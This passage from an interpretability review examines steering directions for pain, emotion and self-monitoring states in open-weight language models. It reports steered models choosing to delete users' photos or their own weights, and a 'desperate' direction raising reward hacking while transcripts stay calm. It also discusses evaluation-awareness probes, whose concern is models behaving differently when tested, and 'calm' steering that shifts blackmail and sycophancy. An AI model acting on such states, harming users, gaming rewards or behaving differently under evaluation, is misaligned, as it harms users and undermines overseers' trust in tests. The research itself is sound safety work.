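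Both checks would show how much the emotion directions leave out, but not whether a feature fixes content or modulates processing, because that is as unclear for an autoencoder feature labelled with a strategy as for a direction labelled with an emotion. Peiris accepts that finding the right description of what drives the behaviour would take further interventions.

### A pain direction in 25 models

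Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tried to find a direction for pain that responds to what happens to the model, not just to the topic of pain. They studied 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the direction by taking the average activation for five kinds of painful situation and subtracting the average for five kinds of control, such as fear and anger, after removing the main directions of variation among the controls.

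This method makes pain look more distinct because it subtracts whatever pain shares with the controls. The pain direction had an average similarity of 0.21 to the negative-emotion direction. When Tagliabue and colleagues instead compared both pain and negative emotion with neutral sentences, the similarity was 0.77.

They used 420 short conversations to test whose pain the direction tracks. In some, the user mistreated the model, for example by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work. In others, the user was suffering, and the rest were neutral. The table gives average readings in standard deviations from each model's mean.

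| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | Suffering user |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 |

The pain reading was higher for mistreatment of the model than for a suffering user in all 25 models. Conversations about a user's physical pain, such as a broken arm, had the lowest pain readings, at −1.43. A direction that only detected talk about pain would have given these conversations the highest readings. Static word embeddings did not reproduce the gap between mistreatment of the model and a suffering user.

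Wording still explains part of the result. When Tagliabue and colleagues changed "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot" and made similar changes elsewhere, the pain reading lost only about half of its rise above the neutral conversations. They also took the readings just before the model's reply, so the direction might represent the pain of whoever speaks next. They acknowledge this, and the directions for the present speaker in Sonnet 4.5 make it plausible. The test therefore separates harm to the next speaker from harm to someone else, but a model could represent either without being in a pain-like state.

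Steering gives more direct evidence about the direction's role. Steering with the direction on neutral prompts ending in "I feel:" made the models write about discomfort and, at higher strengths, worthlessness and failure. This fits the concept reading, especially since the prompt leads the model to name a feeling.

The researchers then fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop them from answering that an AI feels no pain, and gave them a choice between two buttons. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the more harmful option.

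| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

General disruption does not explain these choices. The steered model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering, and got 99.6 percent of simple two-option questions right.

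Pain steering also made the model less likely to choose relief. It chose a button that would relieve its pain with no penalty 56 percent of the time with steering and 86 percent without. Adding a promise of relief to the photo-deleting button lowered that button's share of choices from 75 to 55 percent. If the direction put the model into a state that works like pain in animals, the model should have chosen relief more often.

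A control by Tagliabue and colleagues comes close to separating a change in content from a change in processing. They asked the model which button it would be "better" to press and which would be "worse". The unsteered model always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. The steered model never swapped these answers, as it would have if steering had reversed its judgement. On 52 percent of prompts, it named the harmful button in reply to both questions.

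To keep picking the harmful button, the model must still represent which one is harmful. Steering seems to change what the model does with this information, so the direction looks like a modulating feature relative to the judgement of harm. But as with refusal, the direction could instead carry content about what to do, such as "choose the harmful one".

The experiment shows what the pain direction can do at a steering strength the researchers selected, but the direction may not have the same effects when a conversation activates it. In 140 conversations where a user mistreated the model, the direction was active without steering, yet the model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials. At half the selected steering strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times that strength, choices depended on the position of the buttons.

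### Self-monitoring states set by the prompt

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, make the most explicit claim about modulation. They compare six internal states, including a model's awareness of being evaluated, confidence in its own ability and perceived risk, with neuromodulators such as serotonin, which regulate how the brain processes information without conveying information about the task. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave in use, so being able to read and control its awareness of being evaluated would be valuable.

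Li and colleagues put different wording in front of the same question and trained linear probes to tell the versions apart. The table gives the wording for four states and the probes' accuracy after the first layer of Qwen3-30B.

| State | High | Low | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of evaluation | "Your answer will be scored for correctness" | "A friend is asking you this casually" | 99% |
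| Confidence | "You are a mathematical expert" | "You are a small model that often makes mistakes" | 90% |
| Perceived risk | "This is safety-critical" | "Just a practice problem" | 95% |
| Effort | "Answer immediately" | "Take your time" | 100% |

A probe that succeeds after one layer is probably detecting the prompt's wording, since the model has done little processing by then. Li and colleagues accept that early layers encode features of the wording, and rely on deeper layers and on transfer to a new set of factual questions. The transferred probes averaged 81 percent accuracy in the Qwen models. But the new questions followed the same wording, so a probe for that wording could transfer too. A useful control would place "your answer will be scored" in an email that the model has to summarise, so that the words are present but don't tell the model that anyone is evaluating it.

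The probe results for the two largest models also seem to rest on very little data. Li and colleagues report 400 examples per state, but these models' accuracy at every layer is a multiple of one seventh, within rounding, as it would be with seven test examples.

Their steering experiments test whether the directions affect reasoning. On 16 maths problems, a 14-billion-parameter model got seven right when steered towards confidence, four when steered in the opposite direction, and six when unsteered. In the 30-billion-parameter model, steering towards confidence slightly lowered accuracy and increased hedging. Steering along the effort direction had a larger effect, shortening answers by 28 percent without reducing accuracy. However, the experiment did not include random directions for comparison.

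Steering towards awareness of evaluation made two of the Qwen models less formal, although Li and colleagues had expected a more formal, exam-like style. They suggest that the probe and the measure of formality have opposite signs. The probe may also have found a direction that separates the prompts but isn't the one the model uses.

Audience expertise, their term for whether the prompt asks for an explanation for a researcher or a small child, raises the same issue. Probes could read it almost perfectly in the larger Qwen models, but steering had little effect in the 14- and 30-billion-parameter versions. Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode this state without acting on it. But the models clearly did respond to the prompt, using technical terms for the researcher and simple comparisons for the child, so they must have used the information in some form, even if not along the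 probe's direction. In the largest Qwen model, steering changed the score for this state, but the opposite way from what was intended.

The design cannot separate a modulating state from a represented instruction. "Answer immediately" is content that the model reads, and following it makes the answer shorter. The effort direction could represent "be brief" for the component that plans the reply, while for the components that solve the maths problem it could change only how many steps the model writes out. To show modulation, researchers would have to change the state and check that the model still gives the same account of what the prompt asked for.

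### Two opposite errors

One error is to treat a modulating state as a belief. The results on "better" and "worse" and on free relief are evidence against reading the pain-steered model's choice to delete its own weights as a belief that deletion is better or a desire to escape. Someone who read it that way might try to correct the supposed belief with reassurance or extra training data, and leave the tendency to choose harm unchanged. Likewise, a model that hedges less after steering has not necessarily started to represent itself as an expert.

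The opposite error is to dismiss a direction as only tracking vocabulary because word embeddings can reproduce the probe's score. The "desperate" direction could make reward hacking far more common while the model's writing stayed calm, so someone reading the transcript would have had no warning. This effect matters even if Peiris is right that the direction is only a proxy for a shortage of options.

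Anyone acting on a reading also needs to know what else the direction affects. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "calm" reduced blackmail and reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Steering away from "calm" reduced sycophancy but made the model needlessly harsh.
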